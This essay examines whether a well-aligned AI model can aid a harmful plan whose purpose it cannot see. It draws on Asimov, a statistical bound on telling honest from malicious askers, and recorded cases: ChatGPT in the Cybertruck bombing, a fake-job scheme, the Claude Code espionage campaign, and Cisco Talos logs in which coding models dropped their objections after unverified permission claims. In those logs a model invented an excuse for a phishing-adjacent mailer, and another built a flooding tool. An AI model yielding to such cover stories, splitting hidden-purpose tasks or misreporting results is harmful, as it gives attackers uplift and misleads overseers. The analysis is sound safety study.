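# Can a helpful, well-aligned AI model aid a harmful plan whose purpose it cannot see?

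## What it means to help a plan without seeing its purpose

In Isaac Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun* (1957), robots designed not to harm people are used to commit murder because none of them knows what its task is for. AI assistants can end up in a similar position. A person with a harmful plan can ask for work that looks harmless, and the assistant can do it well and in good faith without learning what it is for. This can be called intent-blind assistance, meaning help given to a plan when the information available to the helper does not reveal the plan's purpose.

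Under the First Law, Asimov's robots may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. This law outranks their duty to obey orders. In his novel *The Naked Sun*, a robot expert named Jothan Leebig uses robots to harm two people. He instructs a household robot to detach one of its arms and hand it to a scientist's wife during a quarrel, and she kills her husband with it. Leebig also tricks the robots of the planet's head of security into putting poison in the man's drink. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993) describes a simpler version of the method, in which a person tells one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and another to serve it.

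Nothing is wrong with these robots' values. The robot that witnessed the first killing broke down because it had allowed harm to a human. When the head of security collapses, Baley, watching by hologram, calls on the robots in the man's house to save him. They carry the poison without knowing it will harm him, and they come to his rescue once they know he is in danger.

Baley concludes that the makers of robots have left some words out of the First Law. His corrected version begins, "A robot may do nothing that, to its knowledge, will harm a human being". The second half likewise forbids a robot only from knowingly standing by while a human comes to harm. This promise is weaker than the original, but it is the only one a robot could keep, since Asimov's robots are, as Clarke puts it, "less than omniscient". Clarke's lesson for engineers is that people can still die from what robots do, even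 if no single robot can knowingly harm a human, because each robot must rely on its own senses and reasoning to apply the law.

### What an assistant reads and how developers train it

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a product built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. The model's context is everything it can read when it answers. This includes instructions from the developer and from any company that has built a product on the model, the conversation so far, and any attached files. It may also include results from searches and other tools and, in some products, stored memories of earlier conversations. Beyond the context, the model has only what it learned in training, which covers a great deal about the world but usually nothing about why a particular person is asking a particular question. It cannot see what that person has asked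 other assistants or how its answer is later used.

The context may include a statement of purpose, such as "I'm a nurse" or "this is for my daughter's school play", but the model usually has no way to check it. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, that the model "typically can't verify who it is speaking with". They add that Anthropic can see patterns across many interactions that a single conversation may not reveal. The model answering a question is therefore often worse placed to judge it than the company that runs the model.

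Developers first train a model on a very large body of text and then train it further to behave in particular ways. The aims of this second stage pull in two directions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the equivalent document for the models behind ChatGPT, lists among its goals both empowering developers and users and preventing serious harm to users or others. For the second goal the standard tool has been refusal training, which teaches a model to decline requests it judges harmful and to comply with the rest. (OpenAI's newer method, safe-completion, scores how safe and how helpful the answer is instead of classifying the asker's intent.)

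A well-trained assistant is strongly inclined to help, by design. Askell and Carlsmith treat an unhelpful answer as having a real downside and never as automatically safe. They don't want a model to refuse a reasonable request because of some very unlikely harm, or to assume bad intent unnecessarily. They also want it to look past the wording of a request to the person's final goals. For example, someone who asks for help with one bug probably wants the whole program to work. So the assistant uses context to guess the most plausible purpose of a request, which for an ordinary request is an ordinary purpose.

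"Aligned" has more than one meaning in this field. OpenAI's document describes models aligned with the needs of users and developers, which makes alignment a relation to particular people. Askell and Carlsmith prefer the term good values, meaning "genuine care and ethical motivation combined with the practical wisdom" to apply them in real situations. For the problem of hidden purposes, the useful sense is close to theirs. An aligned model tries to be helpful and to avoid harm, and it acts well on the information it has. This definition covers the model's aims and judgment but not the results of its actions. Including results would settle this report's question in advance, because no model that contributed to harm would count as aligned.

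Anthropic and OpenAI differ on how far a model should rely on its own view of the good. Anthropic generally favours cultivated judgment over strict rules, with a short list of absolute prohibitions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously. The models are to follow a chain of command made up of the spec and the applicable instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. This difference matters a good deal for other questions but less for this one, because either model has to work from its context, and neither approach supplies information that the asker has left out.

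### Plans and their parts

In what follows, a plan is the whole course of action the asker is pursuing, and the model may see only parts of it. A part is benign if a careful observer who was shown only that request would judge it harmless. In the poisoned-milk case, the plan is the murder, and serving someone a glass of milk is a benign part. Adding an unnamed chemical to the glass is less clearly benign, since a careful observer might well want to know what the chemical was. Because the standard is a careful observer's judgment, a request does not become benign just because a particular robot or model failed to think about it.

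A model's help with a harmful plan matters to the extent that it gives uplift, meaning that it makes a person more likely to carry out a harmful task than they would be without the model. Researchers try to measure uplift by experiment.

Most help given without knowing its purpose does no harm. Suppose an assistant helps forty people design jar labels for a village's homemade jam contest. None of them explains why they want a label, and none needs to. One of them has filled the jars with supermarket jam, but that request reads exactly like the other thirty-nine, so the assistant gives the same help. A print shop would do the same. People who work for others normally help with part of something without being told the whole, and nobody usually considers this a defect.

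The case changes if the cheat mentioned the supermarket earlier in the same conversation. The context then reveals the purpose, and an assistant that designs the label anyway has missed something it could have noticed. This is a lapse of attention or judgment, not intent-blind help, even if the transcript would surprise the assistant's developers. Whether help is intent-blind depends on what a careful reader could learn from the available information, and a model may notice less than that.

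### Persuasion, bad values and error

Askell and Carlsmith trace most foreseeable failures of AI models to one of three sources: harmful values, limited knowledge (of the model itself, the world or its context), and a lack of the wisdom to turn good values and knowledge into good actions. Intent-blind assistance is a case of limited knowledge, specifically of the context. Three other failures can look much the same from outside, since in each of them an assistant does something that turns out badly, but their causes and remedies differ.

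One is persuasion, as when the cheat tells the assistant that the jam came from a shop and asks for a short speech to the judges about picking damsons at dawn. The assistant declines, but the cheat pleads that everybody does it and that it's only a village contest, and the assistant gives in and writes the speech. The assistant had all the information it needed to see what was wrong, and needed only to hold firm. Attempts to talk or trick a model out of its safeguards are known as jailbreaks. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) distinguishes them from the misuse observed in its tests on models of that year, in which a model can contribute to harm with its safeguards intact and without producing a malicious output.

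Lying about a request's purpose falls between persuading the model to help and hiding the purpose from it. If the cheat says that the speech is for a comedy sketch, the lie deceives the model but also alerts it that the request needed explaining. Askell and Carlsmith advise that a model can generally give people the benefit of the doubt, but can still decline a task that would be sufficiently harmful if the person's story were untrue. This advice is sensible, but it works only where the request would be worrying without the story, and a request for a jam label would not be.

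A model with bad values reads the same confession about the supermarket and writes the speech at once, because it gives no weight to the other contestants or the judges. It knows what the speech is for, and no one had to persuade it to help. Similarly, in a later Asimov novel, the Solarians build robots that count only people with a Solarian accent as human, so the robots can injure anyone else without inner conflict. Telling the robot with the glass of milk exactly what its task was for would have saved a life, but the same information would not change what a Solarian robot does to someone without the accent.

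Factual error is the easiest failure to confuse with intent-blindness, since both come from not knowing something. Suppose an honest contestant asks how much sugar to use, the assistant gives half the right amount, and the jam goes mouldy before the judging. The assistant could see the contestant's innocent purpose but made a mistake about the recipe. Clarke puts a similar case beside the poisoned milk: a robot with no training in first aid might move an accident victim and break the person's spinal cord. Both robots do harm they did not foresee, and Baley's amended law excuses both. Training in first aid would correct the first robot's ignorance, but no training would tell the second that someone had poisoned the milk. Similarly, a model could know all of chemistry, medicine and law and still not know what a particular asker means to do with its answer.

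This is also why better general knowledge, which newer models plainly have, should not be counted as progress on the problem without further argument. It helps where knowledge of the world lets a model recognise a purpose from traces in the context, as an experienced pharmacist may recognise a forged prescription from its phrasing. Where there are no traces it has nothing to work on. (Nor is the problem the same as that of dual-use information, which serves both legitimate and harmful ends and raises difficulties even when the model understands perfectly well what the information could do.)

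### The question

The question is whether good values and good judgment are enough to prevent a model from giving intent-blind assistance to a harmful plan. This assumes that the model is aligned in the sense above. Whether present models are well aligned is a separate question, and even a discouraging answer to it would not settle this one. If a model helps a swindler who has announced the swindle, that is evidence about that model's alignment, but it is little evidence about what a better model could have done with a swindler who had announced nothing. The relevant cases are those in which a model did everything that could fairly be asked of it, given the information it had, and its help still served a harmful end.

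Someone who thinks that good values and judgment are enough might reply in two ways. They might say that harmful purposes nearly always leave some mark on the requests that serve them, so a perceptive enough model would notice. Or they might say that a wise model that could not see the purpose would know to hold back, or at least to ask. The robot with the tray could have asked what was in the glass, but Leebig would presumably have answered "milk". The robot could then have refused to serve any drink it had not tested itself. If robots did this at every meal and in every house on Solaria, they would have stopped the poisoner, but they would also have had to treat every owner as a suspect.

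## The argument that good values are not enough

The case against relying on good values alone has four premises.

1. A plan can be harmful even though no part of it is harmful alone.
2. A model acts only on its context, read in the light of what it learned in training.
3. Alignment governs what a model does with the information it has. It does not supply information that is missing.
4. Some benign parts of harmful plans are work that the planner cannot do alone.

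Therefore an aligned model can give uplift to a harmful plan.

The conclusion is only that a well-aligned model can aid a harmful plan whose purpose it cannot see, so one plan that fits all four premises is enough to establish it. Showing that most harmful plans have a visible purpose would narrow the conclusion but not refute it. But the first and fourth premises must be true of the same plan. If anyone could carry out every plan made up entirely of harmless parts unaided, the argument would fail.

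Jones and colleagues concluded in 2024 that "even perfectly-aligned frontier systems can enable misuse" (frontier systems are the most capable ones). They dropped the word "can" from the version they presented in 2025 at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. The earlier wording is safer because nobody had a perfectly aligned model to test, so they inferred the claim from tests on real models. The real models had contributed outputs that were not malicious, and a perfectly aligned model would have had no evident reason to withhold them. Jones and colleagues acknowledge a precedent for this reasoning in Glukhov and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that no refusal mechanism can guarantee safety, because some malicious tasks are combinations of benign ones.

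### What supports the premises

The benchmark *SEAM* (2026) gives the first premise an exact form. It tests computer-use agents, which are AI models that operate a computer by reading its screens and acting on them. Each task consists of an instruction $I$ and a series of observations $o_1, \ldots, o_n$ that the agent meets along the way. The function $harm$ records whether a careful human reader would judge that the action harms the person it is for. Every task must satisfy

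$$harm(I) = false, \quad harm(o_i) = false \text{ for every } i, \quad harm(I, o_1, \ldots, o_n) = true.$$

Suppose an agent is ordering a birthday cake called the house special. One page mentions that Marta cannot eat almonds, another lists almonds among the cake's ingredients, and a third shows that the cake is for Marta. No page is alarming by itself, but the order would make Marta ill. Each task in *SEAM* also has a benign twin, which has the same workflow but changes one fact about the object so that the action is safe. In the cake order's twin, the house special contains lemon and no almonds. An agent that cancels both orders has not detected the danger, since it also refuses when the cake is safe.

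The agent in this example has all three pages, so if it orders the almond cake, it has overlooked something. The benchmark's subtitle describes agents that "Know the Harm Between Screens, and Commit It Anyway". If the page of ingredients is removed, the harmful order and its benign twin reach the agent as exactly the same text, and it cannot tell them apart however careful it is. This situation requires the second premise as well as the first, because the harm is in the combination and the model has only part of it.

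Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend the second premise in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argue, for example, that a model asked to solve a problem or write an essay cannot determine whether the task is homework, so it cannot refuse only the students who are cheating. They conclude that people cannot delegate questions about misuse to models, because the person who deploys a model can leave out the details that matter.

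The standard reference for the third premise is Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), in which an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. Christiano uses the word to describe an assistant's motives, not its knowledge or ability. An assistant that buys apples because it thinks its employer likes them is aligned even if the employer prefers oranges. Learning of this preference would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. An assistant aligned only with its employer would knowingly help a malicious one, so the assistant in this report's question must also aim to avoid harm. The distinction between motive and knowledge applies to that aim too. Asimov's robots tried to avoid harm but failed because they did not know where it was.

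Christiano grants that a broader definition, which also requires an aligned AI to get things right, is defensible. Someone who adopts it can reject the third premise, but only by requiring an aligned AI to know the purpose of everyone who asks for its help.

The fourth premise holds only if some harmless work is difficult. If the jam contest awards points for a botanical drawing on the label, and the cheat cannot draw, then the drawing is a harmless part of the plan that the cheat could not have made. How much such parts improve a plan's chances has to be measured, and the report covers this later.

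### Identical texts, and texts that are nearly identical

The second and third premises have a mathematical core. Suppose an honest person and a malicious person send a model the same text, including all the context. The model's rule for responding, however wise or well-meaning, depends only on that text, so it cannot reliably help one person and refuse the other. Models often choose their words partly at random, so the two replies may differ, but both people have the same chance of getting help.

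In practice honest and malicious askers do not send exactly the same mix of texts, and a model can use the difference. To say how much it can use, we need a measure of how different the two mixes are. Let $P(B)$ be the share of honest askers whose text belongs to some set $B$, and let $Q(B)$ be the same share for malicious askers. The total variation distance, as Bates and Tecchio (2024), in *Modern Mathematical Statistics*, define it, is the largest difference between the two shares that any set of texts produces:

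$$TV(P, Q) = \sup_{B} \, |P(B) - Q(B)|.$$

The distance is 0 when the two groups send the same texts in the same proportions, and 1 when they send no texts in common.

Now let $A$ be the set of texts to which a model responds with help. The model helps a share $P(A)$ of honest askers and a share $Q(A)$ of malicious ones. Since $A$ is one of the sets that the definition ranges over, the gap between the two rates cannot be larger than the distance:

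$$|P(A) - Q(A)| \le TV(P, Q).$$

Scarlett remarks in *Lower Bounds for Estimation and Learning* that this inequality holds "essentially by definition". The inequality also holds for rules that involve chance. Such a rule amounts to drawing a random number and then following a fixed rule that depends on that number. Each fixed rule satisfies the inequality, so their average does too.

If the distance is 0.10, then a model that helps 95% of honest askers must help at least 85% of malicious ones. The jam contest shows where such figures could come from. Suppose contestants asking for a label send one of three kinds of text, in these proportions:

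| Text | Honest contestants | Cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A plain request for a label | 80% | 80% |
| A request that mentions picking the fruit | 15% | 5% |
| A request that mentions the supermarket | 5% | 15% |

(The honest contestants who mention the supermarket bought their sugar there.) The distance between these two columns is 0.10. An assistant that refuses whenever a contestant mentions the supermarket will help 95% of honest contestants and 85% of cheats. To stop many more cheats, it would have to refuse the plain request as well. It would then help only 5% of cheats, but also only 15% of honest contestants. Under either rule, the gap between the share of honest contestants helped and the share of cheats helped is ten points, and no other rule makes it wider.

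Statisticians know this result as a limit on hypothesis testing, the problem of deciding which of two distributions a set of data came from. Here a false positive means refusing an honest asker, and a false negative means helping a malicious one. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, proves that the two error rates of any test add up to at least $1 - TV$, and that a test reaches this minimum if it always picks the distribution under which the data are more likely. In the contest the minimum is 90%, and the first rule reaches it, with 5% of honest contestants refused and 85% of cheats helped.

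This case is closely linked to the case of identical texts. Bates and Tecchio show that if two distributions are a distance $\gamma$ apart, draws from them can be paired so that a share $1 - \gamma$ of the pairs match exactly. Suppose a hundred honest contestants and a hundred cheats send texts that follow the table. They can be paired so that both people sent the plain request in eighty pairs, both mentioned fruit in five, and both mentioned the supermarket in five. In the remaining ten, the honest contestant mentioned fruit and the cheat mentioned the supermarket. The assistant sees the same text from both people in the other ninety pairs, so it can treat the two people differently in at most ten pairs out of a hundred.

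Besides helping or refusing, a model can add a warning, answer part of a question, or give a safer version of what somebody asked for, but the same limit applies. Applying the same procedure to two distributions never moves them further apart. This is the data processing inequality, which Scarlett notes holds for total variation. A model's reply is the output of such a procedure, so malicious askers receive nearly the same mix of full answers, partial answers and warnings as honest ones. A partial answer may still do less harm than a full one, but honest askers will receive it about as often as malicious ones.

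The figure of 0.10 is only an illustration. The true distance will differ between kinds of request, and several objections to the argument are claims about how large that distance is.

### Could a more capable model infer the purpose?

An objector might argue that a very good reader would see signs of harm in a plan whose parts each look harmless to an ordinary reader. People with harmful plans ask for things in an odd order. They include details that an innocent person wouldn't need, or they show no interest in something an innocent person would certainly ask about. If a model were perceptive enough to notice these signs, few real plans would satisfy the first premise.

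This is partly right, and existing models probably miss a good deal. The agents in *SEAM*, for example, had every fact they needed. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) found that models consistently gave more help when requests were worded benignly than when they were explicitly malicious, though the models may have overlooked the harmful purpose in some cases and had no way to see it in others.

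But greater capability only brings a model closer to the limit. Inferring a purpose from a text is a form of processing, so the data processing inequality applies. Knowledge from training does not change this, since the model has the same knowledge whether the asker is honest or malicious. However intelligent the assistant, it would get a gap of no more than ten points from reading the labels requests in the table.

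The objection therefore gets stronger as the distance grows. Bates and Tecchio work out the distance between two bell curves of equal width. Suppose an ideal reader could score every text for suspiciousness, that the score captured everything relevant in the text, and that each group's scores formed one of these curves. If the centres of the curves are one standard deviation apart, the distance is about 0.38. By the inequality, a model that helps 95% of honest askers must then help at least 57% of malicious ones. That figure is only a lower bound, and even the best possible rule would help about 74%. If the centres are three standard deviations apart, the distance is about 0.87, and the best rule that still helps 95% of honest askers helps only about 9% of malicious ones, which would solve most of the problem.

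The objection would therefore defeat the argument if every harmful plan left traces as strong as those in the second case, but that seems unlikely. A malicious asker chooses what to send and has a reason to send what an honest person would. Doing so often takes no effort because both need the same thing, as with the jam labels.

More context can reveal a plan's purpose when more intelligence cannot. Tulsiani considers a tester who sees many independent samples from one of two distributions. If the distributions differ at all, the best test's error rates shrink exponentially as the samples accumulate, but if they are identical, no number of samples helps. One person's messages are not independent samples, so we shouldn't expect the exponential rate, but weak evidence in each message can still add up to strong evidence over many messages. This is the reason to monitor a whole conversation or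 account, which a later section discusses. Such monitoring is consistent with the second premise because it gives the model, or a monitor alongside it, more to read. The inference objection therefore narrows the conclusion to plans that leave few traces in what the model sees.

### Asking for a reason

A model in conversation can add to its context by asking a question, as a good human assistant often does, though the second premise may seem to treat that context as fixed. Christiano describes an aligned AI as deciding when to ask by weighing how much the decision matters to the person, how confident it already is, and how annoying the question would be.

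Asking users for their reasons doesn't make a model worse at telling honest users from cheats, because the model can always ignore the answer. Asking may help, since a few cheats will confess and others will give an answer that doesn't fit what they said earlier. Askell and Carlsmith note that even an unverified reason can make a harmless interpretation of a request more or less likely.

If a model asks what a request is for, the answer comes from the same person as the request. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, objects to safety systems that infer a request's setting from the chat history because adversaries can easily fabricate it. If the cheats answer "it's for my plum jam", as the honest contestants do, the texts of the two groups are as similar as they were before the question. Even a careful observer who sees only a benign part of a plan also has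 no doubts that would prompt a question. By Christiano's criteria, a request for a jam label is a poor occasion for one, since the most likely guess is nearly always right and people would find the question tiresome. If the model asked every time anyway, users would soon learn which answer to give.

Wybitul proposes getting the missing information from a source other than the asker's own account. The system would sort sensitive topics into categories and by default refuse requests that could be either harmless or harmful. It would then open each category to people who had passed an identity check or shown an institutional affiliation or a government certificate. A certificate is hard to fake, so it does help separate people with harmful purposes from those with harmless ones. Identity checks can cost less than two dollars per user, paid once. Wybitul estimates that even if every question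 about pathogens required verification, only 0.85% of queries would meet any extra friction.

This is a good reply to the practical problem, but it supports the argument, because the certificate supplies what the model's values could not. A certificate establishes who someone is and what training they have had, but a certified biologist can still have a harmful plan. The checks also apply only to topics that somebody has listed as sensitive, and jam labels are not among them. To defeat the conclusion, the objection would need a reliable way to check the purposes of ordinary requests as well as sensitive ones. Without that, asking and checking only reduce the number of plans that the conclusion covers.

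### Caution and its price

Another reply is that a model will often not know what its help is for, but a good agent takes its own ignorance into account. A careful pharmacist does not hand over a strong drug just because nothing proves that the customer means harm. On this view, the third premise is true but misleading, because although alignment cannot supply the missing information, it can lead a model to withhold help without it and so give a harmful plan no uplift.

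This is logically correct, since a model that refuses everybody treats the two groups alike and helps no harmful plan. But a model that limits its help to malicious askers must also refuse honest ones, and the inequality sets the minimum share of honest askers it must refuse. With a distance of 0.10, a model that helps no more than 20% of malicious askers can help at most 30% of honest ones. The number of honest people refused also depends on the size of each group. Suppose the jam contest has 4,000 entrants, of whom 100 are cheats, and their requests follow the table. Refusing everyone who mentions the supermarket turns away 195 honest people and 15 cheats. Refusing the plain requests too raises the totals to 3,315 honest people and 95 cheats.

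Narayanan and Kapoor expect models that judge requests without knowing the context to fail to prevent misuse and also to refuse innocent requests "like an overzealous censor". They make an exception for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, which they say models should refuse to produce. They first gave sexual images made without the subject's consent as another exception. A reader then pointed out that a model does not know whether the subject has consented, so it can refuse such images only by refusing all intimate imagery. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed and corrected the essay, but added that refusing all intimate imagery is a trade-off worth making, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify.

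The comparison shows that caution is reasonable where the possible harm is grave and honest people lose little by a refusal. In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, Cullen O'Keefe argues along these lines that it sometimes makes sense to put a safeguard in the model and sometimes in the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Askell and Carlsmith take a similar position for Claude. They tell the model that, outside its few absolute prohibitions, it need not act as "the last line of defense", since Anthropic and the companies that build on Claude can have their own safeguards.

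Caution therefore narrows the conclusion, perhaps by a great deal in the most serious areas. It could defeat the conclusion only if an aligned model were, by definition, cautious enough never to give uplift to anyone. Such a model would have to refuse to help nearly all the honest contestants along with the cheats, so it would not be helpful, which the definition also requires.

### Harmless help from other sources

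The fourth premise faces the most serious objection, which is that truly harmless work is easy to get elsewhere because nobody restricts it. A print shop will make the label, a library has the book, and a friend will check the spelling. On this view, the model saves the planner an afternoon at most. Askell and Carlsmith give this point some weight by listing an action's "counterfactual impact", such as whether the information is already freely available, among the factors that affect how much a possible harm should count.

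If the objection were true of every benign part, the argument would fail even if its first three premises were true. The conclusion is about uplift, and a model doesn't make a planner more likely to succeed by giving help the planner would have had anyway.

However, the objection confuses whether a task is harmless with whether it is easy to get done. Finding the fault in a large program and translating two hundred pages of Estonian are both harmless, but people pay well for them because they can't do them alone, and someone with little money or time may not get them done at all. A careful observer who calls a request benign has judged that it would do no harm, but hasn't judged how scarce the required skill is.

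Jones and colleagues note that somebody who could produce the harmful result alone gains nothing from a model's help, so the argument concerns only people who are limited in some way. They describe two settings in which people naturally are. The first is work that has to run without a person handling each case. The second is work in which models outperform humans, so that no person could produce the result unaided. In the second setting the objection becomes weaker as models improve, because the print shop can replace a model that designs labels, but only another model can replace one that does what no human expert can.

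If five companies offer equally good assistants, removing any one assistant leaves the planner no worse off, so each company can truthfully say that its own model gave no uplift. Yet removing all five might stop the plan. Measuring what AI models contribute therefore requires a comparison with a world where none of these assistants is available, while deciding what a single company should do requires a comparison with a world that lacks only that company's assistant.

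The objection does show that uplift varies with the task and needs checking case by case. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend assessing marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. They report that when they and others applied this test to open models, the added risk was low for the automated discovery of software flaws and substantial for sexual images made without consent. The fourth premise requires only that the added risk is substantial in some cases, because the help is hard to get elsewhere, and that in some of those cases the request itself reveals nothing about the harmful purpose.

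## Hidden purposes and overlooked ones in recorded cases

People often say that an AI model used by a criminal didn't know what it was helping with. That can describe three different situations, and only one of them supports the argument that good values are not enough.

A purpose is hidden if nothing in the model's context reveals it, so that a careful reader of the same text would have helped too. It is overlooked if the context contains enough to work it out but the model doesn't. It is excused if the request itself is worrying but the model helps because the asker gave a reassuring explanation that it cannot check. Only help with a hidden purpose is intent-blind in the strict sense.

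In the jam contest, the purpose is hidden when the cheat just asks for a label. If the cheat mentioned the supermarket earlier and the assistant missed it, the assistant has overlooked the purpose. If the cheat admits that the jam came from a shop but says that the judges are in on the joke, and the assistant then writes the speech about picking damsons, it has accepted an excuse. A more attentive model would overlook less and a firmer one would accept fewer excuses, but neither change would help with a hidden purpose.

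Requests made as part of a real plan rarely all belong in the same category. The same person may send a request that reveals nothing about the plan's purpose on Monday and one that makes it obvious on Thursday, so it makes more sense to classify each request than the whole plan. The classification also depends on what the model could see when it answered, regardless of what the company's records might show.

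### A visible danger and an unstated plan

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army master sergeant, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International hotel in Las Vegas. He also fatally shot himself. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) reports that the day before he rented the truck, he asked ChatGPT questions about obtaining and using explosives. TechSpot reports that he spent about an hour asking them.

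The police and OpenAI gave different but compatible accounts of the exchange. The Star's *Las Vegas Cybertruck suspect used ChatGPT to plan blast, police say* (2025) quotes the sheriff, Kevin McMahill, as saying there was "clear evidence" that Livelsberger used ChatGPT to help plan the attack. McMahill knew of no earlier case on US soil in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a particular device. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given information already public on the internet and had added warnings against harmful or illegal activities. TechSpot went further and called ChatGPT instrumental in the explosion's success, which would be true only if Livelsberger could not easily have found the same answers elsewhere.

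ChatGPT is often described as unaware of what it was doing in this case, and it may have had no way to learn of this particular attack, since the published accounts describe questions about materials but not a confession. But a question about how to use explosives was not a benign part of the plan, because its wording would make a careful observer want to know why somebody was asking.

If OpenAI's account of the warnings is right, ChatGPT's answers also treated the subject as hazardous but still supplied public information. Many people have lawful reasons to ask about explosives, and whether to answer them all is a policy question about dual-use information. The case is therefore weak evidence for intent-blindness, although it is probably the best-known example of a person using a chatbot to prepare an attack.

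A series of questions can point to a device even when no single question does, but it's unclear what someone reading the whole hour of questions together would have concluded. It's also unclear whether refusals would have changed anything. The experts the Las Vegas Review-Journal consulted disagreed about whether ChatGPT's role should raise concerns at all.

### Plans with both hidden and visible parts

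Fraudulent job applications are a better example of a purpose that was at least partly hidden. OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (February 2025) describes a group of accounts whose users seemed to be getting remote jobs at Western companies under false identities. Their methods resembled those of a scheme that Microsoft and Google had linked to North Korea, in which workers take such jobs to raise money for the regime. In June 2025, OpenAI published a second case study under the same title, about users who had begun to automate the process.

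ChatGPT wrote résumés and cover letters for particular job listings, composed answers to interview questions, and invented people who could vouch for the applicants. Once the applicants appeared to have been hired, it wrote code for them, fixed faults, and drafted messages to their colleagues.

Much of this is ordinary work for an assistant. Honest applicants also ask for résumés tailored to a job listing, and honest programmers also ask for help fixing bugs. A request to fix a bug does not reveal that the person got the job under a false name, and the employer even benefits from the fix. If the conversation contained only requests like these, the purpose was hidden from the assistant.

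Other requests revealed much more. Some users asked for cover stories to explain why they avoided video calls or logged in from countries where the employer did not allow it. Others wanted to make a company laptop appear to be in a country where it wasn't. A careful reader might not have guessed that North Korea was involved, but would have seen that someone was deceiving an employer. The automated résumés fall in between. A careers service might also produce résumés in bulk from templates, but the June users supplied profiles of invented personas as well, and a close reading of those profiles gave reason to question whether the people existed.

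Whether a purpose was hidden or overlooked depends on which requests shared a conversation, and OpenAI does not say which did. If someone asked for a cover story and then, in the same conversation, for help with some code, the purpose of the code was no longer hidden. OpenAI also says that it saw only a small portion of the activity in February and could not assess in June whether the operations had succeeded.

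The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is mixed in a different way. In mid-September, the company detected a group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into the systems of technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and reports roughly thirty targets and a handful of confirmed intrusions. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

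Anthropic gives two explanations of why Claude helped. One is that the operators' software gave Claude separate technical tasks that each looked legitimate, "without access to the broader malicious context". The other is that the operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was testing a client's defences. They would hardly have needed this excuse if every task had looked harmless, so presumably some tasks looked suspicious without it.

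The story was plausible at first. Security firms do break into their clients' systems with permission, and much of that work looks the same as a real attack. But Claude also sorted stolen data by its value as intelligence, which is an odd thing for a client to want from a test of its own defences. It also kept track of campaigns over several days, so at least some of the time it had more than one isolated step to judge from. A careful reader in that position would probably have begun to doubt the story. To that extent Claude overlooked a purpose that was visible in the work, although Anthropic's report does not reproduce the exchanges that would settle the question.

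Claude's help was considerable but unreliable. It overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude. It has evidence that the operators passed their access to other teams, but it does not fully know what those teams did with that access.

### Doubts that gave way to an excuse

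Developers' reports usually summarise what a model did and leave out what it said at the time. A study by Talos, Cisco's security research group, supplies some of the missing detail. Talos collected prompt logs and other files from the computers of hackers using AI coding tools, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Google's Gemini. The hackers had accidentally exposed these files online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

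Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, concludes that the models' safeguards "did not provide much protection". Most of the time the user simply claimed to have permission and the model complied, and the researchers found no sophisticated trickery. In these cases the model accepted an excuse for the purpose, sometimes after it had explained what was wrong with the request.

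One operator was building a system to email tens of millions of addresses and find out which were still active. The messages told people that their accounts with a site called Tubely were being updated. When the operator asked whether this was legal, the model answered well. It distinguished a company cleaning up its own mailing list from one writing to strangers, noted that the BigBasket customers whose data the operator held had never signed up for Tubely, and called the plan "phishing-adjacent".

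When the operator argued about the law, the model gave some ground but kept its main objection. Then the operator said that about fifty million of these people had been Tubely users. The model had no evidence for this, but it reversed its assessment and declared that "the ethical question evaporates". It also added an excuse that the operator had not offered, suggesting that names such as BigBasket were only labels for batches of Tubely's own data. The operator's other messages contradicted this by describing the lists as separate audiences from other sources.

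The model had correctly identified the problem, and the facts that should have kept it from changing its mind were still in its context, so ignorance cannot explain this failure. Outside the conversation, Talos also found accounts from 2009 to 2011 of Tubely taking people's address books and sending invitations to their contacts without consent. Knowing this history would have given the model another reason for doubt.

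The model then acted as the system's main developer and engineer. Talos judged that this greatly extended what the operator could do, though the model spent much of its time repairing faults it had introduced. The operator later had it write a series of emails promoting a mobile game, and the logs do not show whether anyone sent them.

In another case the model objected too late. A user with little knowledge of programming asked for a tool that floods a network with traffic, and said it was for testing the protection on a home network. The model asked some questions about the target and then built a basic tool. Later the user mentioned Android televisions, and seemed to control nearly two thousand of them. The model objected, and kept objecting while the user insisted that the devices were virtual machines. Talos thinks the user's wording had already given the purpose away, because people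 who test their own networks don't usually call the tests attacks. Even if it hadn't, the model acted on an excuse that it later had good reason to reject, and it could not take back its help.

Several people in the Talos logs asked models to help find security flaws in companies' systems, saying they hoped to collect bug bounties, the rewards some companies pay for reports of such flaws. In some of these conversations, the model refused to test a company's systems until the user produced the address of a bounty programme or a written agreement. In others, repeating the words "bug bounty" was enough. Talos describes one user whose requests were refused in one conversation and readily accepted in the next, after the user briefly claimed to own the site involved.

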